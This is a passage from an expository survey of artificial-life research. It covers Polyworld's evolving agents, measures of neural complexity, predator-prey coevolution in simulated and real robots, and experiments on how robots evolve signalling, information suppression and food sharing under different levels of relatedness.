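| Foraging | Approached food and circled it while eating | One simulation |
| Following | Moved after other agents | One simulation |

He doesn't give exact numbers of simulations. Tens or hundreds of agents foraged and followed in the one simulation where he saw these behaviours.

Visual response mattered to Yaeger because it showed that selection had begun to make use of the agents' vision. Fleeing is harder to interpret. A recording in *Polyworld Movies* shows an agent that ignores a peaceful neighbour and then runs from one that attacks. The agent may have responded to the attacker's red colour, but an attack also lowers its health, which is one of the network's inputs. A network that speeds up whenever health drops would flee just as well without using vision.

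Fighting only when attacked has a clear advantage over fighting all the time because it saves energy. None of the early populations grazed, although grazing sounds trivial. To graze, an agent has to notice that it is gaining energy and stop moving until the gain ends.

Agents that followed one another formed small swarms, which stayed together for as long as Yaeger could watch them. A swarm keeps mates close, as the cannibals' colonies did, and because it drifts, it also reaches new food when the old food runs out. An attraction to anything bright or moving would be enough to produce this behavior, but Yaeger hadn't analysed the networks, so he couldn't say whether such an attraction had evolved.

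Foraging and following appeared only after he switched to the shorter genome with its evolving groups of neurons. He suspected that the new wiring made these behaviors possible. He may be right, but one simulation is weak evidence, particularly since he was also changing other parts of the program at the time.

Yaeger identified all six behaviours by watching the screen. He used his tools mainly to build intuition, and he didn't compare the agents' rate of attack with that of agents with random networks. Evolved agents clearly attacked one another, but without this comparison it's unclear whether evolution made them more aggressive. He suggested measuring whether agents attack genetically similar agents less often, which would have connected Polyworld to Hamilton's rule, but he left this and many other experiments for the future.

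It is even less clear whether the agents communicate. An agent can brighten or dim the front of its body, which others can see, so agents could signal to one another as Werner and Dyer's agents did. Yaeger wrote that he had not looked for evidence of this and had not found any.

Polyworld's agents can't carry food or give it to each other. They can store energy only in their bodies, up to a limit that depends on their size, so they can't hoard much. Apart from mating, they have few ways to help each other. Yaeger proposed letting agents carry food to give them another reason to cooperate.

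### How agents spread out over food

Yaeger later moved to Indiana University and revived Polyworld with help from Gene Ragan and Nicolas Zinovieff. His project page, *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology*, dates the new version's release to December 2004. He and his colleagues used this version to begin measuring what they had previously only observed.

They started with a prediction from ecology. In 1970 Fretwell and Lucas proposed that animals free to move between feeding places will settle into an ideal free distribution, in which each place has the same share of the animals as of the food. Suppose two places together produce 100 meals a day, 80 in one and 20 in the other, and 50 animals live in each. Animals in the rich place get 1.6 meals a day and those in the poor place get 0.4, so animals in the poor place can eat more by moving. When 80 animals live in the rich place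 and 20 in the poor one, each gets one meal a day and none can eat more by moving.

In *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2006), Griffith and Yaeger tested whether Polyworld's agents would evolve towards this pattern. Food grew only in two bands, which lay at opposite ends of a square world and together covered half its area. Each simulation began with 90 copies of an ancestor that Griffith and Yaeger had designed to approach green, mate with blue, and both attack red and turn away from it. Without evolution, its descendants would have died out. Starting from random genomes gave essentially the same results but took an unpredictable amount of time.

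The simulations lasted 10,000 steps, about 30 typical lifespans. Griffith and Yaeger varied how much of the food grew in the richer band, either by making that band larger or by making its food denser.

| Share of food in the richer band | Share of agents there, if the band was larger | Share of agents there, if the band was denser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | 65% |
| 70% | 73% | 70% |
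| 80% | 84% | 76% |
| 90% | 94% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 99% |

The share of agents in each band was never more than five percentage points from the prediction. These figures leave out agents that were in neither band, usually 12 to 14% of the population. The match was poorer when one band was both much smaller and much denser than the other. Fewer agents than predicted lived in the dense band, perhaps because the crowd there hid the food from view.

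No gene or setting specified how agents should divide themselves between the bands. A further experiment indicated that the division arose mostly from the way food was eaten and replaced. In the main simulations, agents crowded into the richer band and ate its food faster than it returned. Their numbers there then fell, the food recovered, and the agents came back. Griffith and Yaeger then made the program replace each eaten item in the band it came from, so that the richer band always kept its share of the food. The even sharing disappeared, and almost all the agents settled in the richer band.

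The agents had therefore not evolved a sense of how much competition they faced. They went where they were likely to find food, and spread out because crowded places ran out of it. That is still an achievement for networks of 50 to 200 neurons that see only a strip of coloured pixels, but a simpler one than the neat percentages suggest.

The cycles of crowding and depletion also resemble overexploitation, but new food in Polyworld appears at a rate the experimenter sets, however little is left. A population that eats all the food in a band has to wait or go to the other end of the world, but it can't destroy the supply for its descendants. Polyworld therefore puts little pressure on agents to show restraint.

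### Whether selection favours complex networks

Yaeger had hoped from the start that evolution would produce increasingly capable networks, and for this he needed a way to measure progress. He and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns used a simplified version of a measure that Sporns had developed with Tononi and Edelman. It is high when the neurons in a network do different things but still depend on one another:

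*C* = *H*(*X*) − Σ *H*(*x*ᵢ | the other neurons).

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, the amount of information needed to describe its activity. The formula subtracts from this the information still needed to describe each neuron's activity when the activity of all the others is known.

Three neurons, each either on or off, illustrate this. If each switches independently at random, describing them takes 3 bits, and knowing two reveals nothing about the third, so *C* = 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always match, describing them takes 1 bit, and any two determine the third, so *C* = 1 − 0 = 1. If two switch independently at random and the third is on only when they differ, describing all three takes 2 bits, and any two still determine the third, so *C* = 2 − 0 = 2. Complexity is therefore lowest when the neurons are independent, higher when they copy each other, and higher still when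 they combine information.

In *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, Yaeger and Sporns found a modest but statistically significant rise in complexity in ten simulations of 10,000 steps. The number of neurons stayed about the same, but the networks became more densely connected and their learning rates rose steadily. Yaeger and Sporns took this as a sign that evolution favoured learning over fixed behaviour.

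Two features of the experiment made the result hard to interpret. When the population reached its cap of 300, the program killed the agent with the lowest fitness score each time a pair was ready to reproduce, so the experimenters' score still influenced who survived. More seriously, the ancestors had very simple networks. If a network starts near the minimum complexity, random mutations will tend to make it more complex whether or not that is useful. The same could be true of the learning rates.

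### Selection compared with chance

To separate selection from chance, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, ran every simulation twice. In the first run, agents' survival depended on their own behaviour, and the program recorded the time of each birth and death. In the second, the program bred two randomly chosen agents at each recorded birth time and killed one at random at each recorded death time. Both runs had the same population size at every step and similar amounts of mutation, but behaviour affected reproduction only in the first.

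They also stopped using the score to kill agents. Instead, every action used more energy as the population approached its upper limit, and less as it approached the lower limit. They ran ten such pairs of simulations, each 30,000 steps long, or about 400 generations.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose significantly faster under natural selection than under random breeding. The original agents couldn't sustain their numbers, so those with better networks had a large advantage. Complexity then levelled off in the selected populations but kept rising in the random ones, which overtook them at about step 7,000 and stayed significantly more complex from about step 8,000 to the end.

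Yaeger and colleagues attribute the plateau to a good-enough solution. Once agents could find food and mates reliably, most changes to their networks made them worse, so selection removed those changes. In seven of the ten selected populations, complexity then stayed roughly stable. In the other three it rose again after step 20,000, to about the level of the random populations, apparently because a better strategy had appeared and spread.

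The random populations eventually stopped rising too, but only because mutation had thoroughly randomized their genes. By about step 10,000, roughly half the bits in their genomes were ones, and further mutations no longer changed the average.

Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, describes the agents' behaviour over the same period. Under natural selection, they had mostly moved into the food patches by about step 4,000, in nearly the proportions predicted by the ideal free distribution, and little changed after step 7,000. So complexity rose while behaviour was improving and stopped rising when the improvement stopped. Under random breeding, complexity also rose, but the agents never learned to gather where the food was.

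Yaeger also tried using complexity as the fitness function. The program kept a list of the 30 most complex agents so far and bred from them each time an agent died. Complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other simulations.

| What determined which agents reproduced | Mean complexity | Did agents gather at the food? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and mating | 0.275 | Yes |
| Chance | 0.33 | No |
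| The complexity of their networks | About 0.9 | No |

By about step 6,000, most agents in the high-complexity population were spinning in tight circles and ignoring food and one another. Yaeger suggests that spinning fills an agent's view with images that change constantly but have some order, which raises the complexity of its network's activity. Later the agents became more varied, but they still didn't seek food. *Polyworld Movies* includes a similar simulation with moving food patches. Complexity also roughly tripled in that simulation, and the agents never paid much attention to the food.

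These agents' failure to forage isn't surprising, because the program bred them for complexity. They didn't need to find a mate, and finding food helped only if it raised their score. But the result rules out complexity as a general measure of how capable an agent is. A network may become complex through selection for useful behaviour, through random mutation, or through selection for a score that agents can raise by spinning, and we can't tell which from its complexity alone.

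Yaeger concludes that evolution always guides complexity, sometimes upwards, sometimes downwards and sometimes towards stability. His experiments support the rise and the stability, but they didn't test the fall, because he had simplified the analysis by letting neurons and connections use no energy. If larger networks had used more energy, complexity might have levelled off at a lower point, or selection might have trimmed the networks once the agents had stopped changing much.

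*Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior* (Williams, 2019) looked for features that track useful behaviour more closely, again comparing Polyworld's evolved networks with those from a version in which selection had no effect. As populations evolved ways to survive, their networks moved towards a small-world structure, in which neurons form tight clusters but short paths link distant parts. The networks' activity also moved closer to the boundary between order and chaos. Both trends were significantly stronger than chance would produce. They were also stronger in environments where survival was harder, which is better evidence that these features help the agents than a rise over time in a single world would be.

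## Predators and prey evolved against each other, from 1995

In Polyworld, killers and their victims came from the same population. From 1995 several researchers put predators and prey into two separate populations and made each side's success depend on the other's failure. This method, called competitive coevolution, is appealing because it might produce an evolutionary arms race, an idea that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs discussed in 1979. As predators improve, selection favours better prey, and as prey improve, it favours still better predators. If this happened in a computer, each population would present the other with steadily harder problems that nobody had to design.

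Dawkins and Krebs knew that the race could also stop escalating early. One side may wipe out the other, either side may get stuck at a point where no small change helps, or the two may cycle indefinitely.

### Why rising scores do not prove progress

A higher score means a better agent when the task stays the same, but in coevolution the task changes as the opponent evolves. If predators catch 40% of prey in one generation and 60% ten generations later, the predators may have become better hunters, or the prey may have become worse at escaping. If the figure stays at 50%, both sides may have stopped improving, or both may be improving equally fast. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

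The remedy is to save the best agent of every generation and have agents from different generations compete afterwards. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller tested each champion against the champions of earlier generations. Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi also tested it against those of later generations, and called this a Master Tournament.

Two invented tournaments show why this helps. The numbers are the percentage of contests in which the predator catches the prey. In the first, the populations are cycling:

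| Predators from | Prey of generation 10 | Prey of generation 20 | Prey of generation 30 | Prey of generation 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 10 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Generation 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Generation 30 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Generation 40 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

In the second, both are making progress:

| Predators from | Prey of generation 10 | Prey of generation 20 | Prey of generation 30 | Prey of generation 40 |
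|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 10 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Generation 20 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Generation 30 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Generation 40 | 98 | 95 | 90 | 80 |

In every row of both tables, predators catch 80% of the prey of their own generation, so those contests alone cannot distinguish cycling from improvement. Against all the prey, however, the cycling predators of generation 40 average 50%, the same as their ancestors, while the improving predators' average rises from 50% to about 91%. The prey improve too, since each type of predator catches fewer of the later prey.

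Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against opponents in general, including those the population has never met. A population can make local progress indefinitely without making global progress.

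### Pursuers with eyes in front

In 1995 and 1996, Cliff and Miller published simulations of pursuit and evasion in which they evolved the position of the agents' eyes as well as their neural networks. According to Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, while evaders usually evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards, like gazelles. Cliff and Miller hadn't specified this arrangement, but they did give pursuers credit for approaching their target as well as for catching it, so the scoring guided evolution towards chasing.

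Both sides became good at their roles, but mainly against their current opponents. It is less clear whether they were cycling. Simione and Nolfi list the 1996 paper among the experiments that ended in cycles, but two decades earlier Nolfi and Floreano had written that it contained too little data to tell.

### Robots that rediscovered old strategies

Floreano and Nolfi worked with Kheperas, small wheeled robots, both simulated and real. *God Save the Red Queen! Competition in Co-Evolutionary Robotics* (1997) describes a predator with a camera and a much faster prey with simpler sensors. Both soon evolved to avoid obstacles, and the predator also evolved to track the prey by sight. The fullest account of the cycles comes from their 1998 simulations.

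The arena was 47 centimetres square. The predator's camera covered 36 degrees, and its network received a signal indicating which fifth of that view contained the prey. The predator could move at up to 80 millimetres per second. The prey could move at up to 160 but had no camera. Like the predator, it had eight infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres, none of which covered its rear left or rear right. A prey that stood still therefore had at most half a second's warning of a predator coming at full speed.

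The controllers were simpler than those described earlier, with sensors connected directly to two output neurons, one per wheel. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. Each robot competed against the best opponents of the previous ten generations in contests of up to 50 seconds. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey, and otherwise the prey scored 1. The best 20 robots on each side had five offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano repeated the experiment ten times.

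Average performance in the Master Tournament did not rise. The predators kept switching between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come within reach, while the prey switched between lurking near a wall and moving fast all the time.

| | Prey lurks by a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator usually wins, since the prey often notices it too late | Prey usually wins, since it is twice as fast |
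| Predator waits | Prey wins, since the two never meet | Predator usually wins, since the prey runs into it |

If predators chase and prey lurk, prey that keep moving do better and spread. Predators that wait then do better than chasers. Once most predators wait, prey do better by lurking again, and predators then do better by chasing. In the best of the ten simulations, fast-moving prey appeared in generation 21, disappeared after 15 generations, and came back in generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators appeared in generation 10, gave way to chasers after 28 generations, and returned in generation 57. The simulated populations were messier than this cycle, with many variants of each strategy, but the same kinds of behaviour kept coming back.

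### What made the races longer

Repeatedly testing prey against the predators that used to beat an old strategy can keep them from returning to it. Nolfi and Floreano tried this with the Hall of Fame, a method by Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew. They drew each robot's ten opponents at random from the champions of all earlier generations. With this method, scores in the Master Tournament rose steadily. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before but kept them for longer and refined them.

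When the Hall of Fame champions played those from the ordinary experiment, their advantage was smaller than the steady rise in tournament scores suggested. In another set of experiments, Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a 240-degree camera. Ordinary coevolution then produced lasting improvement without a Hall of Fame, and its champions tended to beat the Hall of Fame champions, though results varied a lot between simulations. A rising tournament score is therefore good evidence against cycling, but it doesn't show which method breeds stronger robots. Simione and Nolfi suggest that robots bred against an archive become too closely fitted to the opponents in it.

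The camera probably helped because it gave the prey room to improve. Prey that could barely sense a predator soon gained nothing more from refining their strategy, so they did better by switching to another. Nolfi and Floreano also tried five arenas of different shapes, some with obstacles, reasoning that an ability such as avoiding walls stays useful whatever the opponent does. Some simulations then showed clear improvement, but average performance rose only slightly and only for the first 20 generations.

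Coevolution sometimes produced better predators than evolution against fixed prey. In an arena with 13 obstacles, where each robot carried a lamp that the other could sense, Nolfi and Floreano evolved new predators from scratch against the best coevolved prey. In eight of ten attempts, even the best of these predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. Almost all the early predators scored zero, so selection had almost no differences to act on. Coevolved predators had started against easy prey, and in nine of ten simulations the best of them caught the best prey at least 25% of the time.

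In the reverse experiment, by contrast, evolution from scratch always found prey that could escape a fixed champion predator. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that for some tasks every strategy, however sophisticated, may have a simple counter. If so, no strategy is best against everything, and the most a population can do is switch to whatever beats its current opponent. Cycling would then be a sensible outcome rather than a failure of the method.

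A population can benefit from the race between predators and prey even when it does not escalate. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes digital organisms, which are evolving computer programs without neural networks. The prey explored a range of strategies without any steady escalation, but their behaviour still became more complex. They also became better foragers, apparently by reusing parts of the behaviour that helped them sense and flee predators.

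### Filtering out opportunists

Lasting progress came with Simione and Nolfi's 2019 experiment, which ran for 150,000 generations. The simulated robots were 17 centimetres across and lived in an arena three metres square. Predators and prey could see in every direction, and their networks had ten internal neurons that let them use past observations. Robots that had recently moved a lot slowed down from simulated fatigue. Predators scored more for catching prey sooner, and prey scored more for surviving longer.

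Each population had 80 members. The program picked ten opponents that differed in which strategies beat them, and evolved ten robots against those opponents for 100 generations. It then tested the ten evolved robots and the 80 existing members of their population against all 80 opponents, and kept the best 80 of the 90.

In an invented example, a predator catches 40% of 80 prey. Its descendants evolve to catch 60% of the ten training prey but only 35% of the other 70. Their overall average is (10 × 60 + 70 × 35) / 80, or about 38%, so they rank below their ancestor. Simione and Nolfi call such variants opportunistic. In a plain coevolutionary experiment they would spread, and the population would lose a more general skill.

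Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey of generation 10,000. The prey had also improved, scoring about 0.75 against predators of their own time and 0.9 against those of generation 10,000. When tested against opponents from the end of the experiment, predators made statistically significant gains until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000. Any later improvement may have been too small to detect with five repetitions.

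Simione and Nolfi also ran a version without the filter, and it made no lasting progress of either kind, even though every robot played all 80 current opponents. A simpler filter, which didn't look for varied opponents or give extra weight to beating strong ones, still produced long-term progress, but the robots were weaker. Holding some opponents back for a later check therefore seems to be the essential step.

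The robots' behaviour also became more complex, judging by how often and how sharply they changed speed and direction. Prey evolved to flee both forwards and backwards, and some predators reversed suddenly to block one escape route after another. Average complexity and performance rose together, although some individual improvements made behaviour simpler. Adding a pillar to the arena did not affect whether progress occurred. This result does not support the theory that richer surroundings prevent cycling, but a single pillar is a much smaller change than five different arenas.

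In a world that runs by itself, such as Polyworld, agents that do well against their current neighbours spread, even if their descendants suffer for it later. There is no test every 100 generations against a reserved set of opponents. Simione and Nolfi's experiment shows that an arms race can last, but it gives little reason to expect one in every world with predators and prey.

### Predators that lose track of their target

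Evolved prey can also defend themselves as a group. In *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*, Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012) asked whether prey would evolve to swarm if seeing many animals at once made it harder for a predator to catch one. Each agent had a Markov network rather than a standard neural network. A Markov network is an evolved network of logic rules that uses sensor readings and a small memory to choose the agent's next move, partly at random.

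One predator hunted 50 prey for 2,000 steps at three times their speed. At each step the prey scored a point for every animal still alive, and the predator scored a point for every one it had eaten. A capture at step 500 therefore moved 1,500 points from one side to the other. To add confusion, Olson and colleagues set the chance that an attack succeeds to

*P* = 1/*A*,

where *A* is the number of visible prey close to the target, including the target itself. An attack on a lone animal always succeeded, and an attack on one with three visible neighbours succeeded one time in four.

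Swarms evolved in 70% of the 180 simulations with predator confusion and in none of the 180 without it, where the prey scattered. Each simulation ran for 1,200 generations. The predator attacked swarming prey more often but also missed more often, so about 35 of the 50 prey survived, compared with about 26 without confusion.

The rules behind this were simple. In the final generation, prey ignored the predator and only followed or circled one another. The predators turned until an animal appeared in the middle of their view, then went straight for it, though they seemed to be picking off stragglers at the edge of the swarm. Swarming no longer evolved when Olson and colleagues narrowed the predator's view from 180 degrees to 60, because the predator then saw few other prey during an attack. This suggests that swarming could favour predators with narrow, forward-facing vision. Olson, Hintze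 and colleagues (2016) found a coevolutionary cycle between swarming and the predator's visual system in a follow-up, *Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior*.

The 50 prey in each contest were clones, so any behaviour that saved more of the group could spread. Olson and colleagues chose clones to rule out the possibility that each animal was just hiding behind the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that predator confusion can produce swarms, but it can't show whether unrelated prey would swarm.

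### How much of the aggression was evolved

Experimenters set the goal for these predators, although *Competitive Co-Evolutionary Robotics* (1998) presents competitive coevolution as a way to develop machines that set their own goals. Nolfi and Floreano gave a predator one point for touching its prey and nothing for any other behaviour, and the other predators here also scored by pursuing or catching prey. They attacked more than random controllers would because the experimenters selected them for it. Evolution shaped how they attacked, such as whether they chased prey or waited for it.

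When the only benefit of killing is energy, agents may evolve not to hunt at all. Suppose a chase uses 30 units of energy, one chase in four succeeds, and a carcass provides 80 units. The average chase then brings in 20 units, a net loss of 10, so selection would favour an agent that left such prey alone and ate plants. In the robot experiments, the same hunter would outrank one that never chased prey, because a failed chase scored no worse than no chase and there was nothing else to eat.

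Removing the fitness function doesn't guarantee an arms race either. In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, predators became better hunters without one, but the prey did not improve comparably, and the paper does not claim that the two coevolved. Prey reproduced by being near a predator when the predator died, so they had to stay close to the predators they needed to escape.

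Separate populations also remove one possible disadvantage of violence, because a robot predator could never kill a relative. An attacker in Polyworld could easily destroy copies of its own genes, and killing brought it food but no points. Polyworld is therefore a better place to look for aggression that evolves without being explicitly rewarded, as are the much larger simulations of 2024 and 2025.

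## Robots that evolved to signal, mislead and help, from 2007

From 2007, a group in Lausanne around Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller studied conflict among robots that all need the same food, a milder conflict than that between the predators and prey of the 1990s, which were designed as enemies. Their experiments are the best controlled in the field because the researchers set both how closely related group members are and whether individuals or whole groups compete to reproduce. In most simulated worlds, these are left to chance.

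They got this control from a fitness function. The program scored every robot on its foraging, chose parents by score, and put each new generation into a fresh arena. The robots never starved and did not control when they bred. Evolution could change how a robot earned its score, including how it used a light that had no built-in meaning.

### Food, poison and a blue light

In the 2007 experiment, Floreano and colleagues put ten robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could see the glow from anywhere. To tell food from poison, it had to drive onto the paper disc underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was on the food disc and lost one if it was on the poison disc. Each group had ten one-minute trials.

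Each robot also had a ring that could glow blue, which the others could see with their all-round cameras. Lighting the ring did not reduce a robot's score. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

The controller connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, one for each of the robot's two tracks and one for the light, with no neurons in between. Eight of the inputs gave the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the view. The other two, which were the robot's only memory, jumped to 1 when it touched food or poison and then shrank by 5% per step, halving in about 0.7 seconds.

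Each population had 100 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Under individual selection, the program took the 200 best robots as parents. Under group selection, it took every robot from the 20 best groups. In both cases, the program then formed new groups of ten, made up of either clones (*r* = 1) or robots with separately bred genomes (*r* = 0). The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times, starting from new random genomes each time.

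In an invented example, a robot at the food lights up and attracts another. The newcomer gains 300 points, and the signaller loses 50 in the jostling. If the two are unrelated and the program ranks individuals, the signaller has only lost by signalling. If they are clones, a copy of its genome has gained six times what the signaller lost. If the program ranks groups, the group's total has risen by 250, and the signaller's chance of becoming a parent depends only on that total.

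| Group members | Who competes | Where robots lit up | Foraging compared with robots whose lights were disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Groups | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individuals | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Groups | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Away from food in all 20 | Worse |

Among clones under group selection, robots approached blue light in all 12 populations that signalled food and avoided it in seven of the eight that signalled poison. The populations that signalled food scored about 260 on average, and those that signalled poison scored 197. Floreano and colleagues think food signals worked better because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds, and its blue light stays visible when a crowd of robots hides the food's red glow.

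Robots signaled poison much less consistently in the other two combinations where lights helped. Clones under individual selection lit up 18% of the time they detected poison, and unrelated robots under group selection did so 24% of the time, compared with 82% for clones under group selection.

Group selection also has a drawback. Among the populations with disabled lights, clones under group selection were the best foragers, but unrelated robots under group selection were the worst. A likely reason is that a poor forager in a good group still becomes a parent. This can't happen in a group of clones, where the group's average amounts to ten measurements of the same genome.

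All of this evolution took place in simulation. Afterwards Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved in the same way.

### How an accidental cue became a hidden one

The last row of the table is puzzling because unrelated robots that competed as individuals lit up away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they still tended to approach blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggested that this attraction was left over from an earlier stage. At first every robot flashed at random, and most of the light came from the food because robots gathered there, so they evolved to follow the light. They later evolved to light up elsewhere, which misled rivals and drew them away from the food.

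The first half of this account also helps explain how signalling can start. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that selection may remove a signal or a response before the other appears. But if robots give off information by accident, a response to it can evolve before any robot has evolved to signal. The mating signals of 1991 depended on less likely coincidences between random networks.

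Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this account using only unrelated robots under individual selection, again in 20 populations. In one experiment they made every robot light up at random half the time, so none could evolve to signal or to hide. Even so, blue light was always more concentrated near the food after the second generation, and the robots were reliably attracted to the light after the ninth.

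To measure how much the light gave away, Mitri and colleagues ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to dimmest at each step until it reached the food. They then counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are these proportions, the information is

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4, where *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, *H* is ln 4, about 1.39, and *I* is 0. If it is always in the brightest quarter, *H* is 0 and *I* is 1. If it is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time, *H* is about 1.22 and *I* is about 0.12.

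When Mitri and colleagues let the robots' use of the light evolve, the information it gave about the location of food peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The robots had become good at finding food, and their random flashing revealed where it was. Other robots crowded in, so those that stayed dark while feeding did better. The information fell steadily until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up near food than near poison.

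### Why the light never went out

Information never fell to zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Their attraction averaged 0.06 on a scale from −1 (always moving away) to 1 (always approaching), compared with 0.2 when robots had to flash at random.

Mitri and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. When the light is informative, robots follow it strongly, and a robot that lights up while feeding soon attracts others, so selection against lighting up is strong. As more robots stay dark, following the light becomes less useful and fewer robots do it, so a robot that lights up while feeding loses little. Selection weakens until it removes signallers only as fast as mutation produces them.

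A crowd of robots must also keep its lights off nearly all the time to stay hidden. Suppose six of ten robots are feeding and light up 10% of the time, while the other four roam and light up half the time. On average, 0.6 lights are on at the food and 2 elsewhere. But the food disc covers only 2.4% of the arena, so lights are still about 12 times as dense there.

The evidence for the feedback is reasonable but not strong. Selection against lighting up near food tended to be stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

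Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its normal value after generation 250. If mutation keeps the signalling going, this should reduce it, and the proportion of time robots lit up near food did fall, from 12% to 8%. But the information the signals carried did not fall, because robots with fewer harmful mutations foraged better, and having more of them near the food made up for their lighting up less often.

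Weak selection allowed very different robots to coexist in the same population. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third moved away from blue light, and another third were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average robot.

### Whether this was deception

The press described the robots as lying. National Geographic headlined its account of the 2009 experiment *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. But in her doctoral thesis of the same year, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) revised the 2007 interpretation, concluding that the robots concealed information by suppressing their signals and had not evolved to deceive.

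She calls a signal deceptive if it leaves the receiver worse off than if it had not perceived the signal. An example is the false alarm call a great tit gives to scare others away from food. She calls a signal unreliable if the receiver does worse than it would with a random signal. A robot that switches its light off while feeding makes its light unreliable, and it will also appear to light up "far from the food", the pattern that looked like luring in 2007.

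The way the robots evolved supports her reading. A robot that gained by luring rivals away would have benefited from lighting up more when it was away from the food. In the 2009 experiment, the robots instead evolved to light up less, most of all near the food. They also remained attracted to light, which suggests that following it still helped a little. The information measure can't settle this, because a light that always pointed away from the food would also score 1.

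Unrelated robots under individual selection foraged worse when they had working lights than when they had none, which is harder to reconcile with mere concealment. By Mitri's definition this looks like deception, since robots that saw no signals did better. But the populations with and without lights had evolved separately, and their controllers may have differed in other ways. The direct test is to take robots that evolved with the light, prevent them from seeing it, and measure whether they find the food sooner.

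### Signals become more reliable among relatives

The 2007 groups consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) also tested intermediate levels of relatedness, using groups of eight robots with values of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1. They ran 30 populations at each value, always under individual selection.

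Reliability, which Mitri and colleagues measured almost exactly as they had measured information, rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58). Foraging success also rose (0.64), though it was no higher among clones than at a relatedness of 0.75. As relatedness increased, robots lit up more near food and less everywhere else. To check that signalling caused the difference in foraging, the team evolved other populations that could not see blue light. Relatedness had no significant effect on foraging in those populations.

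The total amount of light was a poor guide to honesty. It didn't change significantly with relatedness, and populations that used their lights more tended to forage better if the robots were clones (a correlation of 0.88) but worse if they were unrelated (−0.49). Biologists often count how frequently animals signal because they can't see what the receiver sees. This result suggests that such counts can mislead, including when they are used to look for communication in simulated worlds.

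These experiments agree with the direction Hamilton's rule predicts, but they can't test its threshold because the cost of attracting other robots wasn't fixed in advance. It depended on how many robots were already at the food.

### Sharing food, with the costs and benefits fixed

Waibel and colleagues solved that problem in 2011 by defining help as giving up points. Eight robots had 60 seconds to push eight food items to the white wall of an arena half a metre square. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept *c* points or gave them up so that the other seven split *b* points equally.

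They set relatedness by mixing clones. One group had seven robots with the same genome and one robot with a different genome. When *b* = 1, sharing an item gives each companion 1/7 of a point.

- One of the seven copies shares. Six of the seven recipients are its clones, so copies of its genome gain 6/7, or about 0.86 points.
- The odd robot shares. It has no clones in the group, so copies of its genome gain nothing.

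Averaged over all eight robots, the gain is (7 × 6/7 + 0) / 8 = 0.75 points. This is *rb* with *r* = 0.75. The average matters because the robots can't recognise their clones and don't know which kind they are. Sharing should spread if a kept item is worth 0.25 points, since a genome for sharing then gains more through its copies than it gives up, but should disappear if a kept item is worth a full point.

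Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five cost–benefit ratios. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. They set the lowest ratio at 0.01 instead of zero because, at zero, unrelated robots would have gained nothing by collecting food.

In every case, sharing became common when *r* exceeded *c*/*b* and rare when *r* was lower. When the two were equal, a genome did equally well whether or not its robot shared, so selection favored neither behavior. Average sharing then stayed close to its starting level of one half, but individual populations drifted apart, with more than ten times the variance found on either side of the threshold.

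Sharing never reached exactly 0% or 100%, because mutation kept producing exceptions. The further *r* was from *c*/*b*, the closer the populations came to these limits, as expected if selection was working against a steady supply of mutants.

### What the match with Hamilton's rule means

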